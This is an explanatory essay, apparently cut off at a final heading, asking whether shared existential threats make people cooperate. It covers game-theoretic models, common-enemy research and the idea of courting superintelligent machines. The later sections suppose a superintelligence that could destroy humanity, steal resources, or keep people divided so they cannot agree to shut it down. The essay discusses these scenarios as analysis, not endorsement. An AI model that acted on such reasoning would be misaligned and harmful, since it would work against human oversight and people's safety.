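# Whether an external existential threat increases human cooperation

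## What is being asked, and the games used to answer it

An external existential threat is a danger from outside a group that could destroy the whole group or end its future for good. Many people expect such a danger to make those who face it cooperate. The hypothesis that a shared enemy or hazard raises cooperation among those who face it is called the common-enemy effect. The economist De Jaegher (2021) reviewed the research on it in *Common‐Enemy Effects*. The enemy may be nature, one person or another group. Another version of the idea is that people facing extinction by superior machines would cooperate to win the machines' favour.

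The answer is not obvious, because danger gives people reasons to act in different ways. When an army approaches a town, each resident has a stronger reason to want a defensive wall, but still has the same reason as before to let the neighbours build it. Each resident also has a new option, which is to go out and offer the army a gift. Their choice depends on what they expect from each other and from the army.

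### Four things that "cooperation" can mean

Cooperation means making a sacrifice that benefits others as well as oneself, but this definition does not specify who the others are. Suppose an army has taken a town. Residents who blow up the railway at night are engaged in joint resistance, which is cooperation among the threatened people to remove or withstand the threat. A widow who shares her coal with strangers is behaving more kindly to people in general, which the army may never notice. The stationmaster who runs the army's trains on time is obeying the threatener. His deputy, who tells the officers who blew up the line, is helping the threatener against other people.

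People ordinarily call all of this "cooperating", including the stationmaster's conduct, which fits the definition only loosely. If he or his deputy does what he thinks the stronger party wants, in the hope of mercy or reward, he is favour-seeking.

The same change can increase one of these and decrease another. Suppose 30 adults in the town work with the saboteurs and 10 inform for the army. If 20 of those 30 become informers instead, the number of people cooperating with one side or the other is still 40, but the resistance has lost two thirds of its members. A finding that "cooperation rose" under threat is therefore hard to interpret without knowing who cooperated with whom.

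Historical responses to a single threat have covered the whole range. In *Ordinary Jews*, Finkel (2017) compared how Jews in the ghettos of Minsk, Kraków and Białystok responded to the Nazi genocide, and grouped their strategies as cooperation and collaboration, coping and compliance, evasion, and resistance. Reading Religion's review of the book lists cooperation and collaboration as separate strategies and counts six in total. The responses differed although all three communities faced destruction by the same power, so the size of the danger cannot have been the only factor. Finkel looks for the reasons in each community's earlier experiences.

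### Kinds of threat

In *Existential Risks*, the philosopher Bostrom defined an existential risk as one that could wipe out the intelligent life that began on Earth, or drastically and permanently reduce its potential. He added that a danger humanity as a whole would survive, such as ten years of a Nazi-style empire, can be fatal to a persecuted ethnic group. The group under threat may therefore be a town, a people or a state. Including these smaller groups matters for evidence, because humanity has hardly any experience of outside threats to everyone at once.

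How people can respond to a threat depends partly on whether it is intelligent, whether it can make deals, and whether it arises independently of them or some of them build it.

| Threat | Blind or intelligent | Able to make deals | Origin |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Asteroid | Blind | No | Independent of people |
| Invading army | Intelligent | Yes | Independent of the people it invades |
| Superintelligence | Intelligent | Possibly | Built by some of the people it threatens |

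Superintelligence here means an AI system far more capable than people in almost every domain. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (2026) points out that writers also use the word in other senses, including "transformative economic capability".

Unlike an asteroid, an intelligent attacker can look for the weakest point in a defence. De Jaegher and Hoyer (2012) argue in *Cooperation and the common enemy effect* that this changes the game the defenders play with one another. Trying to win a threat's favour makes sense only if the threat can make deals. People can offer an army the food, roads and quiet it wants, but they have no way to bribe an asteroid.

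It is uncertain whether people could bargain with a superintelligence. In *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, the economist Thompson (2025) imagines a system that gives no weight to human welfare and aims to make paperclips, for which it needs zinc that people own. Such a system has a reason to trade if it would lose less by trading than by stealing. If people had nothing useful to it, or if neither side could trust the other's word, bargaining would be impossible, however intelligent the system was.

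The last property does not follow from the other two. Global warming, for example, is blind, but people cause it. Superintelligence can be called "external" only once it is running and acting outside human control, because until then AI companies are creating the danger.

### The prisoner's dilemma

Game theory is the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. A game consists of players, the options open to each, and a payoff to each player for every combination of choices. The payoffs reflect everything a player cares about, so caring about the other players changes a player's own payoffs.

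The prisoner's dilemma is a game in which each player does better by not cooperating, though all would be better off if all cooperated. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised it at the Rand Corporation and tried it out on two colleagues in 1950. Albert Tucker later added the story about prisoners, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) retells. Two suspects in separate cells each do better by confessing, whatever the other does, but if both confess, both end up worse off than if they had kept silent.

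The numbers below come from the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Robert Aumann's and Thomas Schelling's Contributions to Game Theory* (2005), a background paper to that year's economics prize. In this example, two neighbouring countries each decide whether to pay for a shared defence. "Defect" means not cooperating, and your payoff is listed first in each cell.

| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
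| --- | --- | --- |
| **You cooperate** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **You defect** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the other country cooperates, you get 2 by cooperating and 3 by defecting. If it defects, you get 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. You do better by defecting in either case, and so does the other country, so you both defect and get 1 when you could each have had 2. Trust does not help, because even if you are certain the other country will cooperate, you still get more by defecting.

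Repeating the game can make cooperation the better choice. The philosopher Skyrms (2001) gives an example in *The Stag Hunt*, with every payoff one point higher than in the table, which does not change the reasoning. After each round there is a 60 per cent chance of another. If both players cooperate until the other defects, and always defect after that, each can expect 7.5 points in total. A player who defects from the start against such a partner can expect 7. With such a partner, cooperating is therefore better.

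Cooperating earns less than defecting when the chance of another round is below 50 per cent. At 40 per cent, the totals are 5 for cooperating and about 5.3 for defecting. This complicates the idea that an existential threat unites people. Self-interested people cooperate partly because they expect to meet again, and a threat that makes another meeting doubtful weakens that reason. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences lists a high chance that dealings will end for outside causes, along with large numbers of players, among the conditions that make cooperation harder to sustain.

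### The stag hunt

In a stag hunt, cooperating is best if the others cooperate, but not cooperating is safer if they may not. The game comes from Rousseau's story in which hunters can catch a deer only if everyone stays at his post, but a passing hare may tempt one of them away. In Skyrms's version for two hunters, hunting stag together is worth 4 to each, hunting stag alone is worth nothing, and hunting hare is worth 3 whatever the other hunter does.

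In this game, nobody gains by deserting a reliable partner, because a share of the stag is worth 4 and a hare is worth 3. But a hunter who thinks his partner is as likely to leave as to stay expects only 2 from the stag, so he takes the hare. With these payoffs, the stag is the better choice only if he is more than 75 per cent sure that his partner will stay.

The problem gets much worse as the group grows. Suppose the hunt needs everyone, and each companion will independently stay with a probability of 90 per cent. The stag is then worth 3.6 on average with one companion, 3.24 with two, and about 2.9 with three. That last figure is less than the hare is worth, so a party of four will hunt hares even though each of them is quite dependable. David Hume made the same point about draining a meadow, which two neighbours can agree to do but a thousand cannot.

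Doubt can also start a fight that neither side wants. In another game from the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, two generals get 4 each if both stay peaceful and 2 each if both attack. If only one attacks, he gets 3 and the other gets 0. Each prefers peace if the other stays peaceful, but does better to attack unless he thinks the chance of that is above two thirds.

In a stag hunt, inspections, public pledges and a record of kept promises can be enough to produce cooperation, because they give players confidence that the others will cooperate. But in a prisoner's dilemma played only once, somebody has to change the payoffs.

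Skyrms also found that choosing partners can help people cooperate. In a model he built with Robin Pemantle, stag hunters who could do so learned to seek each other out, and prospered. This remedy is of little use against a threat to all of humanity, because people can't choose who faces it with them.

### Public goods and free-riding

A public good is a benefit that reaches people whether or not they helped to pay for it. *An Essay on Bargaining* (Schelling, 1956) describes a drainage ditch behind one house that would protect two houses. It costs $1,000 and is worth $800 to each owner, so neither would dig it alone. If they split the cost, each gains $300. But each would gain $800 if the other paid for everything, which creates a temptation to free-ride, or enjoy a shared benefit while leaving its cost to others.

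Two neighbours will usually reach an agreement. To study cooperation in larger groups, researchers use the public goods game, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats as a prisoner's dilemma with many players. Suppose ten people have $10 each, and whatever they put into a common pot is tripled and shared equally among all ten. If everyone gives all $10, each person ends with $30. If one person gives nothing while the other nine give everything, that free-rider ends with $37, the $10 kept plus $27 from the pot. If nobody gives, everyone stays at $10.

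A person who gives $10 gets only $3 back. In a group of a thousand, the same gift would still produce $30 for the group but return only three cents to the giver. Deflecting an asteroid is a public good for several billion people.

### Threats and promises that people can believe

A threat or promise is credible if its maker would have reason to carry it out when the time came. Some threats only need to be stated, such as a warning that one will fight if attacked. Schelling explains that credibility is harder to establish when carrying out the threat would also hurt the threatener, who must then find a way to commit to it.

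He explains binding with the example of a buyer to whom a house is worth $20,000. The buyer makes an irrevocable bet with a third party to forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. A price of $17,000 would now cost him $22,000, so he means it when he refuses to go higher. A seller who sees the bet has to take $16,000 or keep the house.

Thompson applies the same test to a superintelligence in his zinc model. The system moves first and either trades or steals. People then decide whether to punish a theft. In numbers chosen to fit his ordering of the payoffs, the system gets 3 from trade, 5 from a theft that goes unpunished and −2 from one that people punish. People lose 10 if they let a theft stand. If they would lose only 4 by punishing it and taking the zinc back, they will do so, and the system, foreseeing this, trades. If they would lose 12 by punishing, and nothing else changes, they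 will put up with the theft, so the system steals even if they have threatened to punish it. Thompson also assumes at first that people are strong enough to punish a superintelligence at all, but he later drops this assumption.

*Insights from ‘The Strategy of Conflict’*, a summary of Schelling's later book, observes that a successful threat never has to be carried out, while a successful promise has to be kept. This makes promises harder to honor. Suppose an army outside a town offers mercy if the town opens its gates. A siege is worth 1 to the army and −5 to the town. If the gates open and the army shows mercy, the army gets 3 and the town gets −2, which is better for both. But once the gates are open, the army can sack the town, which is worth 5 to the army and −10 to the town. The townspeople expect this and keep the gates shut. This is a commitment problem, in which a deal that would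 help both sides fails because one side will later have reason to break it.

### Three views, and where they part

One view is that a common threat leads the people who face it to resist together. Another is that people who face a stronger party with something to give will try to win its favour, and will cooperate with each other as far as they think that pleases it. A third is that a stronger power divides people, because some gain by siding with it and others gain by letting their neighbours do the resisting.

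They part on these points:

- Whether danger makes contributing worth its cost to the person who contributes. If free-riding still pays, fear alone will not produce joint resistance.
- Whether people have good reason to believe a stronger party's promises. Without that, courting it buys nothing.
- Whom people helped in past wars and disasters, and at whose expense.
- Whether people regard machines as a threat common to all of them. Some may see a tool, or an ally against other people.
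- Whether the states and companies that build advanced AI would gain by holding back if their rivals did the same, as in a stag hunt, or would gain by pressing on regardless, as in a prisoner's dilemma.

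## The view that a common threat unites people

In sociology the view goes back at least to William Graham Sumner, who argued in 1906 that war with outsiders brings peace within a group. Georg Simmel argued in 1908 that having an enemy pulls the members of a group together, and Lewis Coser took up Simmel's claim in *The Functions of Social Conflict* (1956).

Coser thought an outside conflict united a group only if its members already thought the group worth preserving and saw the danger as a danger to all of them. Otherwise the conflict could pull the group apart. A town usually meets these conditions, but it is less clear that humanity does. Coser also argued that a government could exploit the effect by finding an enemy abroad when it wanted unity at home.

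In the best-known experiment, the psychologist Muzafer Sherif and his colleagues brought 22 boys, aged about eleven, to a summer camp at Robbers Cave State Park in Oklahoma in 1954. They split the boys into two groups and kept them apart for about a week, so that each group formed its own habits and loyalties. Then they had the groups compete in a tournament with prizes only for the winners. The boys insulted each other, burned each other's flags and raided each other's cabins. Shared meals and films did not reduce the hostility. In the last stage, the staff set up problems that affected everyone, including a failure of the camp's water supply and a truck that would not start. The boys worked on these together, and over several days most of the hostility went away.

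*Reputation and Cooperation in Defense* (Hugh-Jones and Zultan, 2012) cites Sherif's summer camp study as evidence that an outside threat to both groups led them to cooperate and think better of each other. The water shortage fits that description, but the stalled truck was not much of a threat, and nobody was attacking the camp. The groups had a real enemy only during the tournament, when they competed against each other, and the boys then grew closer to their own group and further from the other. So Sherif's evidence that rivals can unite comes mostly from shared problems that took many people to solve, where the boys could see immediately whether their joint effort had worked.

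Ronald Reagan extended the idea to the whole world in September 1987, when he told the United Nations General Assembly that the differences between nations would quickly vanish if they faced an alien threat from beyond the Earth. He then suggested that war was already such a threat. Jackson, Gray and Castelo (2020), in *Why having robot co-workers might make you less prejudiced*, suggested that robot workers might have an effect similar to that of the alien attack in the film *Independence Day*, which makes the people of Earth put aside their differences. They had some experimental support for this suggestion.

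In *Technology Roulette* (2018), a report for the think tank Center for a New American Security, former US Secretary of the Navy Richard Danzig argued that armed forces racing for technological superiority will sometimes lose control of what they build. Pathogens, AI systems and computer viruses that another country releases by accident "could become as much our problem as theirs". Deterrence does not prevent such releases because they are not deliberate. Danzig therefore wanted the United States to work with its opponents on reporting systems, shared controls, contingency plans and treaties.

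Danzig's precedent was nuclear arms control. Interviewed for Breaking Defense's *Why A 'Human In The Loop' Can't Control AI* (2018), he argued that the Cold War agreements, though laborious and imperfect, had made the world safer. There were nine nuclear powers, when many experts in the 1960s had expected dozens, and rivals had hotlines and inspections. But he did not expect such cooperation to come easily. He thought people's relations with each other were a harder problem than their relations with technology.

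Reagan was imagining an enemy, whereas Danzig was worried about accidents. An enemy can give people a better reason to cooperate than an accident does, even though its ability to think makes it seem worse.

### Why a cleverer enemy can make cooperation possible

Much of the research since Simmel has assumed that an enemy changes how people feel about each other, and there is some experimental support for this. Lojowska (2022) found that the threat of an electric shock reduced free-riding and helped groups keep cooperating over time. An exploratory analysis linked the more cooperative responses to people who were already inclined to help others, so the threat may have mostly strengthened an existing tendency.

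De Jaegher and Hoyer wanted to know whether a common enemy could also unite people who stay as self-interested as before. In their game, two defenders share a resource worth V to each of them, and each decides whether to pay a cost C for defence. A single attack then falls on one defender, and both lose the whole resource unless that defender has paid. Two countries on the same low coast are in roughly this position, because water that gets past one country's dyke may flood them both.

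De Jaegher and Hoyer assume that C is less than V but more than half of V. Let V be 3 and C be 2, and suppose first that the danger is a storm equally likely to hit either country. Your payoff again comes first in each cell.

| Storm | The other defends | The other does not |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **You defend** | 1, 1 | −0.5, 1.5 |
| **You do not** | 1.5, −0.5 | 0, 0 |

If both of you build dykes, the resource is safe and each of you gets 3 minus the cost of 2, which is 1. If neither of you builds, the storm destroys everything and you both get 0. If only you build, half the time the storm hits your stretch of coast and the dyke holds, and half the time it hits your neighbour's stretch and you both lose everything. The resource is therefore worth 1.5 to each of you on average. Your neighbour gets 1.5, but you paid 2 for the dyke, so you get −0.5.

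This is a prisoner's dilemma. Building a dyke costs you 2 and brings you an expected benefit of only 1.5, whatever your neighbour does. So neither of you builds, and you each get 0, although you would each get 1 if you both built.

Unlike a storm, an attacker may be able to see who in the group has paid for defence and strike wherever there is a gap.

| Attacker | The other defends | The other does not |
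| --- | --- | --- |
| **You defend** | 1, 1 | −2, 0 |
| **You do not** | 0, −2 | 0, 0 |

If you both defend, the attacker would lose something by attacking and achieve nothing, so there is no attack and you each get 1. If only you defend, the attacker strikes your neighbour and the resource is gone. Your neighbour gets 0, and you get −2 because you used points on a defence that the attacker went around. If neither of you defends, you both get 0.

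The payoffs when both of you defend, and when neither does, are the same as before. The mixed cases are now worse for both of you, which makes cooperation possible by turning the game into a stag hunt. If you are both defending against the storm and you stop, you save 2 and lose 1.5 on average, because there is a good chance that the storm will miss you. If you do the same against the attacker, you save 2 but lose 3, because the attacker will certainly find you. The attacker unintentionally punishes free-riding, so the defenders do not need a police force to do it.

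The difference grows with the size of the group. Suppose ten countries share the coast and all of them defend. Your own dyke still adds the full 3 to your expected payoff against the attacker, but only 0.3 against a storm that hits one country at random, because there is a 90 per cent chance that the storm will hit another country.

This also means that the attacker would have been better off knowing less. It moves second and can see who is exposed, so no defender wants to leave a gap.

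De Jaegher and Hoyer extend the argument to people who are not sure what kind of danger they face. Let p be the probability that the danger is blind, like a storm, rather than an attacker. If both people defend, each still gets 1. Someone who stops defending gets 1.5 if the danger is blind and nothing if it is an attacker, so their expected payoff is 1.5p. Joint defence can therefore survive as long as p is below two thirds. People who think there is more than a one-in-three chance of an attacker may cooperate even when the danger is a storm.

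A government that wanted its people to cooperate would then have a reason to tell them they faced an enemy, whether or not they did. This is a rational version of Coser's point about governments. The people in the model understand the government's motive, so its announcement gives them no information, but they can still cooperate if they already thought an enemy likely enough. If p is above two thirds, people fail to cooperate even against a real attacker unless the government can prove the attacker exists.

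This model doesn't cover the accidents Danzig describes. If the model were complete, warnings about AI accidents would produce less cooperation than warnings about a hostile machine. But the amount at stake also matters.

### Larger stakes, and deterring the next attack

Danger can also promote cooperation by making it more valuable. The biologists Mesterton-Gibbons and Dugatkin made this argument in 1992, and De Jaegher and Hoyer summarise it. The argument starts with a prisoner's dilemma in which you lose by acting whether or not your partner acts, but you lose less if your partner acts too. For example, you might lose 1 by acting with a partner and 3 by acting alone.

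Suppose a common threat, which could be just a hard winter, makes conditions harsher and adds 2 to each figure. Acting with a partner now gains you 1, while acting alone still loses you 1, so the prisoner's dilemma has become a stag hunt. If it adds another 2, the gains are 3 and 1, so you do better by acting whatever your partner does, and joint action is the only stable outcome. Biologists call this by-product mutualism, because each animal acts for its own sake and benefits the other only as a by-product.

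The same happens in the coastal game if the stakes rise. If a dyke still costs 2 but the value of the shared resource rises from 3 to 5, your own dyke is worth 2.5 to you against a storm, which is more than it costs. You and your neighbour therefore each build one whatever the other does. In general, De Jaegher and Hoyer's game against a blind hazard is a prisoner's dilemma only while the value of the resource (V) is less than each defender's cost (C) multiplied by the number of defenders.

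In an existential threat, V is about as large as it can be. Two great powers that both believe an AI accident could destroy them should each be willing to pay for safety on their own account, because V is divided by only two. This is the most favourable case for Danzig's hopes, but it depends on both powers believing in the danger, since a one per cent chance of losing something worth 300 justifies no more spending than the certain loss of something worth 3. Eight billion individuals have much less reason to pay. Each has a life to lose, but one person's share of the defence makes almost no difference to whether a blind hazard kills everyone.

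Hugh-Jones and Zultan suggest that people also cooperate to discourage the next attack. They begin with the London riots of August 2011, when people whom the rioters had not threatened formed patrols and hundreds of volunteers helped to clean up, although they could have stayed at home and let others do it.

In their model, an attacker picks a member of a group at random, and another member can give up something to help the victim. In "strong" groups, members always help one another, perhaps because they are relatives or expect to deal with each other for years. In "normal" groups, members have no such reason to help. The attacker wants to rob people who will not get help, but cannot see which kind of group it is facing, so it attacks once or twice to find out. If the victims get help, it may leave and try somewhere else.

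A normal group therefore gains by behaving like a strong one. Suppose an attack takes 10 from its victim, there are ten people in the group, and each values the next round at 90 per cent of the present one. Each person's expected loss is 1 per round, and the losses from all future rounds add up to 9 in today's terms, so stopping the attacks is worth 9 to every member. A selfish member might give up 5 to help a neighbour even if the help reduced the neighbour's loss by only 2, because the real benefit is that the attacker goes away. The argument works even if strong groups are extremely rare.

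A reputation for solidarity is a public good, but each member has a powerful reason not to be the first to free-ride on it. Once one member fails to help, the attacker knows that the group is not strong, and the others stop helping too because nothing they do can restore the bluff. Cooperation can therefore collapse suddenly. Hugh-Jones and Zultan predict that a threatened group will become both more willing to help and more sensitive to whether others are helping, which is a more specific claim than Simmel's and easier to test.

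The model fits raiders and burglars better than it fits an existential threat. It assumes that the attacker is an opportunist with other options, and that the group survives the early attacks, since otherwise there would be no later attack to deter. If a first strike could destroy everyone, people would have to show that they stood together before it came. Hugh-Jones and Zultan extend their model to cooperation before a conflict, where the attacker watches how members treat each other in ordinary matters and then decides whether to attack. Only something like this version could apply to people facing a superintelligence.

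De Jaegher's review of the field separates four lines of work that use game theory. One is about threats that make each player's effort more critical, as in the coastal game. Another consists of experiments on how rivalry between groups changes behaviour. A third is about players who form coalitions against another player in a contest. For example, Kovenock and Roberson showed in 2012 that when two players each fight the same opponent on separate battlefields, the richer of the two may gain by giving some of its resources to the poorer. The fourth formalises the saying that the enemy of my enemy is my friend. The psychologist Fritz Heider gave a reason for this in 1946: if you and I are enemies who share an enemy, whenever I hurt you I help someone I hate.

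### Where the case is weakest

Even when the clever enemy turns the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt, cooperation is only possible, not assured. Both countries may still leave the coast undefended, and neither would gain by defending it alone. With V at 3 and C at 2, defending is worthwhile for a country only if it is more than two thirds sure that its neighbour will defend too. De Jaegher and Hoyer acknowledge that failures to coordinate are common in laboratory games of this kind, though far from universal. As in the original stag hunt, it is also harder to be confident that others will cooperate when the group is large.

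An enemy who understood this could try to make each defender a little less sure of the others, and so avoid having to defeat a united defence.

The result also depends on defence being expensive. Suppose a dyke costs 1 instead of 2. Against a storm, it is worth 1.5 to its owner, so both countries build. Against the attacker, a country that builds alone spends 1 and gains nothing, so the game is still a stag hunt. When dykes are cheap, then, facing an intelligent enemy instead of a storm makes cooperation uncertain. De Jaegher and Hoyer give the example of a row of houses. If fires start by accident and alarms are cheap, each owner installs one. If an arsonist is looking for houses without alarms, an owner who expects the neighbours to do nothing has no reason to install one.

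The paper describes doing nothing as the less risky outcome in this case too, but its own payoffs do not support this. With a cost of 1, defending is worthwhile if you are more than one third sure that your neighbour will defend. If your neighbour is equally likely to defend or not, defending earns you 0.5 on average and doing nothing earns you 0. A clever enemy can still make things worse when the cost of defending is low, but the defenders have a better chance of coordinating than the paper suggests.

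Two great powers facing an existential threat would find almost any defence worthwhile. They would therefore have enough reason to act against a hazard with no intelligence, and an intelligent enemy could only reduce their cooperation. An intelligent enemy does more to increase cooperation when there are many defenders, because each defender's share of the protection against an unintelligent hazard is then worth less than what they give up to provide it. But large groups also find it hardest to be sure that everyone will do their part.

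Another condition is that the defenders share enough of what they stand to lose. Imagine that two households each have only their own house to protect, worth 3, and that an alarm costs 2. A burglar will try to rob one of them. If neither has an alarm, each has an even chance of escaping and can expect 1.5. If both have alarms, each gets 1. Each household uses its alarm mainly to divert the burglar to the other house. Both would be better off without alarms, but neither can safely remove its own, because the burglar would then choose that house. De Jaegher and Hoyer compare this to distant countries that have a common enemy and spend too much on arms.

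If part of what each household could lose were shared and the total stayed at 3, joint defence would be worthwhile once the shared part exceeded a third of the total. A danger that would kill everyone if it killed anyone easily meets this condition, but one that might destroy some countries and spare others may not.

The argument also assumes that each defence is of little use without the others. A missile shield may be different, because one country's shield can partly protect its neighbour. Suppose a shield costs 2 and saves 60 per cent of the shared value of 3 when the attack falls on the country without one. A meteorite is equally likely to hit either country, so a country that builds alone keeps the full value half the time and 60 per cent of it the rest of the time. That is worth 2.4 on average, a gain of 0.4 after paying for the shield, so one country builds and its neighbour relies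 on that shield. If an enemy always aims at the country without a shield, building alone is worth only 1.8, which is less than the shield costs, so neither country builds.

Other models of common enemies also give mixed results. Hoyer and De Jaegher (2023), in *Network disruption and the common-enemy effect*, studied players who build links with each other while an enemy tries to cut those links. When links are expensive, the enemy can stabilize an efficient network that would otherwise be unstable. But Hoyer and Haller (2019), in *The Common Enemy Effect under Strategic Network Formation and Disruption*, found a range of very high link costs at which players may form an efficient network without an enemy and no links at all with one.

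### An enemy that plans ahead

So far the attacker has reacted to the defenders without considering how its behaviour affects them. De Jaegher and Hoyer show that an attacker who saw that its habit of finding gaps keeps both of them defending would do better by committing itself to strike at random. The threat would then be like a storm, which would put the defenders back in the prisoner's dilemma, and neither would defend.

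Suppose the attacker counts the value the defenders keep as its own loss, so its payoff is −6 if the resource survives, and an attack reduces its payoff by 4. If it strikes at gaps, and the defenders are as likely to unite as not, it gets −6 half the time and −4 the other half, an average of −5. If it has committed itself to striking at random, nobody defends and it gets −4, a gain of 1.

If the attacker could see that only one country had a dyke, it could not credibly promise to strike at random. The defenders know that a random strike would give it −7 on average, because it would hit the dyke half the time, while striking the unprotected country would give it −4.

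De Jaegher and Hoyer describe two ways around this. The attacker can visibly choose not to acquire any means of seeing who has defended, or it can delegate to an agent whom it pays only for random attacks. They give the example of a competition authority trying to break up a price-fixing cartel. If the authority investigates the firms that are careless about secrecy, each firm has a reason to be careful, and the cartel survives. If it instead pays its staff to audit firms at random, each firm can leave the precautions to the others, and an audit eventually exposes them all.

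*Collective action and the common enemy effect* (De Jaegher and Hoyer, 2014), a later version of the work, states the conditions more exactly. The enemy's intelligence matters only if the defenders act first and visibly, and if the attacker cannot commit to random attacks. Defending in secret would therefore not produce the effect, because an attacker who cannot see a gap in the defences cannot punish anyone for leaving it.

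When defence takes few resources, the enemy does better by attacking the weakest point than by attacking at random. Defenders would protect themselves against random attacks anyway, whereas targeting the weakest point makes lone defenders feel that their efforts are useless. The threat is credible because the enemy would want to attack the weakest point in any case. An enemy with enough foresight could therefore consider how many resources defence takes and choose whichever way of attacking discourages it more.

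*By-product mutualism with evolving common enemies* (De Jaegher, 2017) examines whether the effect of danger on cooperation changes when the attacker can choose how often to attack. It uses an evolutionary model, in which successful behaviour spreads over time. When the number of attacks is fixed from outside, greater danger can promote cooperation under fairly broad conditions. This happens when the defenders' efforts depend little on each other, and also when they depend heavily on each other but cooperation requires a large sacrifice. When the attacker sets the number of attacks, greater danger promotes cooperation only if the defenders' efforts depend very little on each other. If they depend heavily on each other and cooperation requires little sacrifice, greater danger discourages it.

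## The view that people would cooperate to win the machines' favour

The coastal countries in De Jaegher and Hoyer's model could build dykes or leave gaps, but they could not please the attacker. Suppose they could, and that the attacker liked to see people treat each other well. Everyone who feared it would then have a selfish reason to be good to others, and the threat would produce cooperation without anyone having to fight.

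Nobody seems to have argued at length that people would cooperate to win the favour of superintelligent machines. The idea appears in fiction, popular writing and the documents of a small church, usually as advice on how to behave.

The 1951 film *The Day the Earth Stood Still* presents a version of this view with clear rules. An alien called Klaatu comes to Washington and explains, in a closing speech reproduced in Scientific American's *Reel Life*, that his people have handed their policing over to robots. The robots patrol the planets and act automatically against any aggressor, so nobody dares to attack. Now that people on Earth have nuclear weapons and spaceflight, they must join this arrangement or see their planet burned to a cinder. But Klaatu adds, "It is no concern of ours how you run your own planet," so people could satisfy the robots and still oppress each other at home.

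Mo Gawdat, a former chief business officer of Google X, comes closer to the idea that machines will judge people by how they treat each other. In a 2022 webcast, Walker & Dunlop's *Scary Smart*, he compared the machines to children who learn their values by watching their parents. He argued that a machine that reads 30,000 hateful replies to a politician's post will conclude that people attack anyone who disagrees with them, and may then attack people who disagree with it. He wants people to behave like good parents in front of their children, and thinks that if even one or two per cent did so, it could make the machines doubt that humanity is vicious. When his host teased him about thanking Siri, Apple's voice assistant, Gawdat joked that the machines would be nice to him when everyone else was in trouble.

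In the argument, the machine copies the behaviour it sees, rather than remembering and rewarding the people who were kind to it, as it does in the joke. People who behave badly therefore benefit from the good example as much as those who set it.

The engineer Anthony Levandowski founded a church called Way of the Future in 2015 for the worship of a "Godhead based on Artificial Intelligence". Axios' *Anthony Levandowski's Church of AI has shut down* (2021) quotes that phrase from the church's founding documents. Eternity News' *One robot to rule us all* quotes its manifesto: "it may be important for machines to see who is friendly to their cause". This is a clear case of seeking the machines' favour, and it divides people into friends of the machines and everyone else. The church dissolved at the end of 2020, but Religion Watch's *On/File* (2023) reported that Levandowski had revived it.

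Some people say they are polite to chatbots as a hedge against a robot uprising. TechRadar's *Are you polite to ChatGPT?* reports a December 2024 survey by its publisher, Future, of 1,028 people in the United States and the United Kingdom. Among people who used AI, 67 per cent of Americans and 71 per cent of Britons were polite to it. Of these polite users, 18 per cent in the United States and 17 per cent in the United Kingdom gave this reason, which is 12 per cent of all AI users in each country. The others said that it was simply nice, or right, to be polite. Only about half of the respondents used AI, so the 12 per cent is roughly 60 people. Tom's Guide's *New survey reveals how polite we are to AI assistants*, from the same publisher, called their fear "tongue-in-cheek" and said that the figure had been 18 per cent in the previous poll.

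Talker Research's *48% of Americans think you should speak politely to AI*, a June 2024 poll of 2,000 Americans, found that 39 per cent thought people's past behaviour towards AI would one day count in some way. Yet the most common reason polite respondents gave for their politeness, at 68 per cent, was "it's just my way". People may also be polite for a selfish reason unrelated to fear. In Ipsos' *Nearly one in five give Britons turn to AI for personal advice*, a British poll from July 2025, 36 per cent thought that politeness made a helpful answer more likely.

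Saying "please" to a machine takes almost no effort, and the politeness is directed at the machine rather than at other people. So the polls are not evidence that anyone would give up something valuable to please a machine, or treat other people better for its sake.

### What would have to be true

Set out as an argument, the view has six premises:

1. The machines can destroy humanity and have not decided whether to do so.
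2. They care how people behave.
3. People know what behaviour the machines want.
4. The machines can observe it.
5. They will spare those who comply.
6. One person's conduct affects the result.

If all six are true, each person has a reason to comply. Complying will mean cooperating with other people if that is what the machines want.

A machine could have the power to kill everyone and still be undecided about whether to do so. Turchin (2021) addresses *Message to Any Future AI* mainly to what he calls a "Young AI", a system that has begun to improve itself but is not yet superintelligent. He points out to it that killing everyone is irreversible, so a machine that waits keeps both options. But while the machine is weak, people would do better to switch it off than to please it, which makes waiting dangerous for the machine. Once nobody can switch it off, it can wait safely, but by then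 it may already know everything about people that could affect its decision. The view therefore requires a period in which the machine is safe from people and has still not made up its mind about them.

This view also requires a machine that cares how people behave. A machine that wanted only something people own, like the zinc in Thompson's model, would not object if people used slaves to mine it.

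A machine might care how people treat each other if it had absorbed human values in training, or if its developers had trained it to approve of kindness. It might also care out of caution, because people who break their promises to each other will probably break their promises to a machine. Gawdat, in *Mo Gawdat on the unstoppable growth of artificial intelligence*, asks what cows would think of humanity if they became superintelligent. A machine that thought it might one day be at people's mercy could look at how they treat animals to predict how they would treat it.

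But caution could just as easily make a machine dislike human cooperation. People who trust each other and keep their promises are good at resisting together. If a machine saw people as a possible danger, it might prefer them to be selfish and suspicious, because they would then find it harder to agree to shut it down. This is probably the most serious problem for the view, because it applies to any machine that has no special liking for people and is still vulnerable, and people would be especially anxious to win over such a machine.

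People who have written appeals to future AI mostly offer it reasons for mercy that have nothing to do with how people behave. Turchin lists about 40 such reasons, many of which depend on the possibility that the machine is in a simulation. He builds on Rolf Nelson's 2007 promise that a friendly AI, if people managed to build one, would run a copy of the hostile AI in a simulated world and turn the copy off if it destroyed the simulated humanity. A hostile AI could not tell whether it was the original or the copy, so sparing people would be safer. One weakness, according to Turchin, is that the hostile AI may not believe that Nelson would have any influence over a friendly one.

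Mercy would also take only a small share of the machine's resources. Turchin calculates that if an AI with the resources of a galaxy gave people a millionth of them, they would have the energy of 100,000 stars. He considers two objections. The machine might ignore all small chances of large rewards, or it might find an equally small reason to kill people for every small reason to spare them. He replies that the chance of being in a simulation is not small, and probably above one half, and that the machine can always kill people later but can't undo it. The second reply assumes that people would do the machine no harm in the meantime. The machine could prevent such harm by locking them up, but then it would not show the benevolence Turchin hopes for. He estimates that publishing the text improves humanity's chances by about one per cent.

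Turchin and Nelson are trying to persuade the machine to spare people, whereas the view under discussion depends on people changing what they do. If the appeal worked completely, the machine would spare liars and thieves along with everyone else, and nobody would have a new reason to behave well.

### Guessing what the machines want, and being seen to do it

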